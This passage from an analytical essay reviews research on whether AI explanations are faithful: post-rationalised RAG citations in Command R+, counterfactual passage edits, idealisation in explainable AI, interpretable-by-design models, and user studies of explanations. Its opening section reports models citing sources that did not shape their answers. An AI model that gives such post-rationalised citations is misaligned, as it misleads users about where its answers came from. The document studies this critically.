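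*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) gives the example of a model that answers "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany and cites a page that supports the answer. That support makes the citation *correct*, but it is *faithful* only if the page also had a causal effect on the answer. If the model answered from memory and then picked a supporting page, Wallat and colleagues call the citation *post-rationalised*. The user sees the same text either way. Some systems write the answer first and search for supporting documents afterwards, which rules out faithful citations.

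To look for post-rationalisation, they tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to answer from documents. The experiment had four steps:

1. Give the model real user questions, each with five passages from Wikipedia, and record which statements it supports with citations.
2. Append one of those statements to a different document. Most are only two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin", so without context they support nothing.
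3. Ask the question again with the altered document among the passages.
4. If the same statement appears in the new answer, check whether the model now cites the altered document for it.

The statement reappeared in 63% to 70% of the answers. The last column of the table refers to those.

| Document that received the statement | Questions | Altered document cited |
|---|---|---|
| a random document | 1,344 | 12% |
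| one the model had judged relevant but not cited | 702 | 57% |
| one the model had cited for something else | 829 | 55% |

Wallat and colleagues summarise this as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness. But that figure is for one kind of planted document and doesn't measure what share of the model's ordinary citations are unfaithful. The experiment does show that a few matching words are often enough to make the model cite a document on the right topic. The answers didn't necessarily come from memory, though. The passage the model originally cited was apparently still in the input, so the model could have taken the answer from there and added a second, baseless citation. Wallat and colleagues also note that the test assumes the planted words don't change how the model reaches its answer, and that results for one model may not hold for others.

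A more direct test is to change the cited passage itself. One of Wallat and colleagues' conditions for faithfulness is that if someone alters the relevant information, the model should either answer differently or reach the answer in another way, such as from memory. The second possibility makes the test hard to interpret. The table shows what we would expect for the question about Germany.

| Source of the answer "Berlin" | After removing the passage | After changing "Berlin" to "Bonn" in it |
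|---|---|---|
| the passage alone | another answer, or none | Bonn |
| memory alone | Berlin | Berlin |
| the passage, with memory as a backup | Berlin | Bonn |
| memory, with the passage as a backup | Berlin | Berlin |

If the model can also answer from memory, removing the passage doesn't change the answer, even though the passage produced it, as in the Suzy and Billy example. Changing "Berlin" to "Bonn" in the passage identifies this case. But neither test shows whether a model that still answers "Berlin" would have used the passage if it had not known the answer. The model may also treat a passage that contradicts its memory differently from one that agrees with it, so its response to "Bonn" is imperfect evidence of how it used the original passage.

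*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) uses alterations of this kind to test explanations instead of retrieved passages. A model first answers a question from an explanation. The procedure then calls for editing the explanation as little as possible so that it supports another answer, and the model answers again. The prompts contain no other text to answer from, so a changed answer shows that the model can follow the explanation, but not that the explanation determined an earlier answer. To test a citation this way, we would edit the cited passage and leave the rest of the input unchanged.

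The dataset *Faithfulness-QA* (2026) also uses substitutions, swapping the names of people, places and other entities to train RAG models to follow their context. A model that always followed its context would pass the substitution test, and its citations would be more likely to show where its answers came from. But it would also repeat errors in the retrieved page, answering "Bonn" if the page wrongly said so.

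## When an incomplete explanation is acceptable

People can't use an explanation that lists everything a model computed, such as all 2,000 of ProtoPNet's matches for a bird photograph, so any readable display leaves most of it out. Scientists leave things out too, and some philosophers argue that this can make their explanations better. Their argument is a good defence of omitting features that made no difference to the output. It less clearly defends omitting the features that decided the output, or presenting evidence against the output as support for it.

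### Idealisation in science and in explanations of models

The ideal gas law relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas by treating its molecules as if they never interacted. They do interact, but at low pressure and high temperature the interactions hardly affect the result. Philosophers call this kind of deliberate distortion an *idealisation*.

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, uses the comparison with the gas law to defend *post-hoc* methods such as LIME, which explain a model after the fact. Critics object that LIME fits a simpler model that computes something different from the original and sometimes gives different outputs, so the simpler model probably offers a rationalisation rather than much understanding. Fleisher accepts that the two models differ but rejects the conclusion, because the gas law also misdescribes gases and students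 who learn it still understand gases better.

On this view, idealisations help in three ways. They make a model simple enough to understand. They can *flag* what doesn't matter, as when LIME greys out the unimportant parts of a picture. They can also *focus* attention on one pattern by setting aside things that do matter. For example, biologists use a model with an infinite, asexually reproducing population to explain why vampire bats feed hungry neighbours. Real population sizes and sexual reproduction affect how traits spread, but leaving them out makes the long-run benefit of sharing easier to see. LIME focuses by considering only inputs similar to the original. It may ignore a feature that would have to change enormously to affect the output, which suits a loan applicant who wants to know what a small change could achieve.

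Flagging justifies omitting features that made little difference. In the second penguin picture, the black back contributes 2 to a margin of 22, so a display without it misleads nobody about the output. Omitting a feature that decided the output would have to count as focusing, and the comparison with science is weaker there. A biologist knows that real bat populations are finite, but someone looking at ten prototypes doesn't know what the other 1,990 contributed. The defence works only if the display also shows what it leaves out. The line that Srivastava and colleagues add to their concept lists, giving the total contribution of all other concepts, is a simple way to do this.

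I doubt that any version of the argument covers evidence with the wrong sign.

An idealisation distorts the background to get one pattern right, but the highest-activation display for the second penguin gets the pattern itself wrong, because it shows the royal beak as a reason for "emperor" when the beak counted 80 against that output. Captioning the display "closest matches found" would make it accurate, but it would then no longer be presented as an explanation of the output.

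### Separating idealisation from deception

Some simplifications in science do mislead. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, describes a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution that treated deposits from roads as spreading only 5 km, while those from farms travelled much further. This saved computing time but put too much of the blame on farms, and the modellers later removed it. Sullivan thinks Fleisher shows that explanation methods aim at good idealisation, but not that they achieve it, and proposes checking them in stages:

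1. **Purpose.** What is the explanation for, and does that suit the setting?
2. **Practice.** What kind of distortion does the method use, and what justifies it?
3. **Ideals and rules.** Which values govern the practice, and which tests show that the method meets them?
4. **Presentation.** Do users understand the explanation's purpose and limits?

An idealisation fails if it falls short at any stage or if the stages don't fit together.

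For the tests, Sullivan starts from Strevens's view that an idealisation may distort only what makes no difference. Let $b$ be the model, $e$ the explanation model, $X$ the full set of features, and $I$ the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant. Two possible rules are

$$\text{map: } e(x)=b(x)\ \text{ for every input } x,\qquad \text{elimination: } b(X\setminus Y)=b(X)\ \text{ for every } Y\subseteq I .$$

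A third rule, *prob*, requires only that another rule hold with a probability above some threshold. Sullivan reports that the best method in one comparison agreed with the original model just under 85% of the time, so it fails the map rule. Sullivan knows of no experiment that tests elimination.

If a decision layer only adds up its features' contributions, we can test elimination with arithmetic. The most damaging removal is of every omitted feature that favoured the output, so with two classes, a display passes if those features' contributions add up to less than the margin. (The keep-only test is more lenient because it also removes the omitted evidence *against* the output.) The table applies the elimination test to the second penguin picture and to the redundancy example, where the margin was 4A + 4B + 0.1C − 3.

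| Features shown | Omitted features that favoured the output | Their total contribution | Margin | Passes elimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| royal beak | emperor beak, neck patch, black back | 132 | 22 | no |
| emperor beak, neck patch | black back | 2 | 22 | yes |
| C | A, B | 8 | 6 | no |
| A | B, C | 5 | 6 | yes |

Elimination rules out both displays that show only the feature with the highest activation, but the displays that pass can still mislead. The display with the two emperor features omits 110 points of evidence for the royal penguin. The display with only A corresponds to the bank that cites a short contract and doesn't mention ethnicity. Whether these omissions are acceptable depends on the explanation's purpose, which is a good reason to start there, as Sullivan does.

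### Models that are interpretable by design

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that we should avoid the problem by using models that people can read directly. A separate explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, since a perfectly faithful one could replace the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and users have no reason to trust it if they can't tell when it is wrong.

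Users can detect some errors in an explanation model by running it and the original model on the same input and comparing the outputs. A more serious problem occurs when the explanation model produces the same output from different features. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history but not race. Because race is correlated with both, an explanation model could reproduce many of the predictions from race, and would then give a false account of how the original model works. Rudin suggests calling such results "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

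An interpretable alternative to a black box can be very simple. COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict rearrest, uses more than 130 factors. On data from one Florida county, a list of three if-then rules about age, sex and earlier offences had similar error rates. Rudin considers a legal ban on black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

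Rudin's proposal is hard to argue with where an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A model with three rules can be shown in full, so nobody has to choose which parts to include. But some models that are interpretable by design, such as ProtoPNet, which Rudin helped to create, are still too large to show in full. The design solves the problem only if the complete calculation is short enough to display, as it nearly is in PIP-Net. The proposal also helps little when no equally accurate interpretable model exists. Rudin's best evidence concerns tables of data with meaningful columns, and nobody has a short list of rules that can do what a large language model does.

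### What different purposes require

Developers looking for faults can often work with a rough explanation, because a wrong lead wastes only the time it takes to check. Fleisher describes a classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies until LIME showed that it relied on snow in the background. Even Rudin accepts that a post-hoc explanation would have exposed a medical network that had learned to read the word "portable", which identified the equipment, on X-ray images. Sullivan likewise thinks the prob rule may be enough for debugging, although people affected by a decision may want the actual reason rather than the most probable one.

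Showing the wrong features can still lead a developer to look for an error in the wrong place. Suppose the bird in the second penguin picture is actually a royal penguin, so "emperor" is a mistake. The highest-activation display would point the developer to the royal beak, which the network detected correctly, but the errors are the high activations for the emperor beak and neck patch. A display that looks fine doesn't show that the model is working properly either, since the model may be relying on a feature the display leaves out, such as snow.

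Someone contesting a decision needs more than a clue about what caused it. Fleisher, who defends idealisation, holds that a person denied a loan is owed the moral reasons for the decision, and that the reasons given must be the ones that determined it. The explanation therefore cannot omit a feature that decided the outcome, however much simpler that would make it.

Advice on how to get a different decision can be correct without giving the main reason for the original one. Suppose a model rejects an applicant by a margin of 1, to which ethnicity contributes 6 and existing debt contributes 2. Paying off the debt would reverse the decision, so "pay off your debt" is correct advice, but it leaves out ethnicity, which is the larger reason for the rejection and an illegal one. Sullivan accepts such omissions only if the explanation makes clear that it is advice about what to change.

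Scientists who use a model to learn about what it models can tolerate more error in an explanation, provided they test what it suggests. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, argues that an explanation may be partly false if researchers acknowledge its limits and check its implications against evidence, and calls this *bounded factivity*. Oh's example is a study in which Klein and colleagues trained models on pancreatic tissue from people with type 2 diabetes. Explanations of the models highlighted fat cells near the islets, the clusters of cells that produce insulin and other hormones. The researchers then measured the distances and found that patients' islets were significantly closer to fat cells, after allowing for age, sex and body mass index.

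The measurements support that finding whether or not the explanations described the models correctly. The defence is therefore convincing for scientific discovery, but the finding is little evidence that the explanations were faithful. Oh replies to Rudin that interpretable models are simplifications too, since they only approximate the world. That is true, but a reader can still see why a readable model gave its output, even if the model is wrong about penguins. Oh acknowledges that the argument relies on one case study, sets ethical questions aside and doesn't say how to measure whether an explanation stays within its bounds.

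People deciding whether to rely on an output need to know how strong the opposing evidence was. For the second penguin, a display could show both class scores, 137 and 115, with the main contributions to each. Showing only the emperor's beak and neck patch would make a fairly close decision look clear. Experiments are needed to measure how much such displays mislead people.

### What people infer from explanations

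*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 online studies with 50 participants each. In one task, participants saw a model's output with an explanation and judged whether the output was correct. The table shows how often they judged outputs for bird photographs correct.

| Explanation | Believed when correct | Believed when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM heat map | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet heat map | 75.6% | 57.6% |
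| ProtoPNet prototypes | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree prototypes | 66.0% | 62.8% |

Participants believed more than half of the wrong outputs with every method. ProtoPNet's explanations helped them somewhat, since they believed correct outputs about 20 percentage points more often than wrong ones. Kim and colleagues attribute the results to confirmation bias. But they had no comparison group without explanations, so we can't tell how much of the belief came from the explanations and how much from a general tendency to assume the model is right.

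Even a complete explanation may not be enough for people to identify a model's output. BagNet adds up the values in each class's heat map and chooses the class with the highest total, so the maps contain all the evidence that decides between classes. Participants who saw four of these maps identified the model's output 50.4% of the time when it was correct and 30.0% when it was wrong, compared with 25% for guessing. They apparently found it hard to add up colours by eye, which is an argument for showing the totals as numbers.

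For ProtoPNet, Kim and colleagues showed the matching image regions and left out most technical details, because the full explanation seemed too complex in pilot studies. Their results therefore concern how convincing the matches looked, and don't show whether people would notice that other features had outweighed those matches.

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) came closer to testing this in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*. They kept only the prototypes with the highest activations and checked how often a network's output stayed the same. Relatively few prototypes were enough to preserve ProtoPNet's outputs, although Soria and colleagues found that guaranteeing an output usually takes many more. But on bird photographs, only 12% of ProtoPool's outputs stayed the same with the top ten prototypes, and only 39% with 100 of its 202.

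Online participants then saw the top ten prototypes for an image, with a relative confidence for each match and numbers in place of class names. They were asked which class the model had chosen. Across 607 of these displays, they were right 96.0% of the time for ProtoPNet, 92.9% for TesNet and 48.8% for ProtoPool.

These results don't cover misleading displays, because Davoodi and colleagues excluded every image whose output changed when they kept only the top ten prototypes. Participants could also succeed by counting how often each class number appeared, without judging the pictures. In a separate experiment, people considered only 40.4% of ProtoPNet's matches conceptually similar. So predicting an output from a display doesn't show that someone understands what the model detected in the image.

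Hase and Bansal (2020) used a stricter test of prediction in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. They collected 2,166 responses from 32 undergraduates about models that classified film reviews or predicted income brackets. In the *forward* test, students studied some examples, then predicted the model's outputs for new inputs. In the *counterfactual* test, they saw an input and its output, then predicted the output for an edited version of the input. Students answered the same questions before and after seeing explanations. The models were right on half of the inputs, so guessing the true answer didn't help students predict the output.

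Only two of the improvements were statistically significant. LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11.3 percentage points, from an average of about 71%, and a prototype method raised accuracy on the counterfactual test by 9.5 points, from about 63%. Hase and Bansal made 20 overlapping comparisons, which would produce about one significant result by chance, so these gains are uncertain.

Unlike ProtoPNet, the prototype method gave each input the class of its closest prototype, so no later weights could override the match shown. Its success supports showing similar examples when similarity decides the output, but we can't infer from it what happens when other features decide.

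Students' ratings of the explanations did not predict whether they answered correctly. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 on a seven-point scale was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 percentage points. Asking users is therefore a poor way to find out whether an explanation shows the model's reasons.

The most recent of these studies, *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026), tested whether explanations improve people's own decisions. It asked 363 people to identify fraudulent emails and 342 others to distinguish two species of sparrow. Each person classified ten items, and the model was right on eight of them. The table gives participants' accuracy with different kinds of support.

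| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| none | 76% | 73% |
| the model's output | 81% | 79% |
| the output and its concepts | 83% | 82% |
| the output and concepts that users could change | 83% | 83% |

Showing people concepts did not significantly improve their overall accuracy compared with showing them the output alone. But when the model was wrong about an email, concepts helped people answer correctly more often (68% of the time, compared with 55% without concepts).

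Users can run a removal test themselves by changing a concept and watching the output. They did this sensibly, changing sparrow concepts in 33% of cases where the model had detected them wrongly and in 5% of cases where it had detected them correctly. About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Among the rest, accuracy on sparrows was 86%, significantly above the 79% for people who saw only the output. Some of this difference may be because those who tried the feature were more motivated, though excluding people who never changed a concept made no difference for emails.

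Bogani and colleagues' model used only six concepts and displayed all of them, so the study shows what people can do when they see every feature that enters the decision layer. It doesn't show how they would cope with seeing five concepts out of hundreds, or with more than two classes.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of showing the wrong features. To do that, researchers could select photographs for which a prototype network's closest matches did not decide the output. They could then randomly assign people to see either those matches or the largest contributions to the margin. They could ask both groups what would happen if a feature were absent and whether they would accept the output. A third group that sees only the output would show whether a misleading explanation is worse than none.
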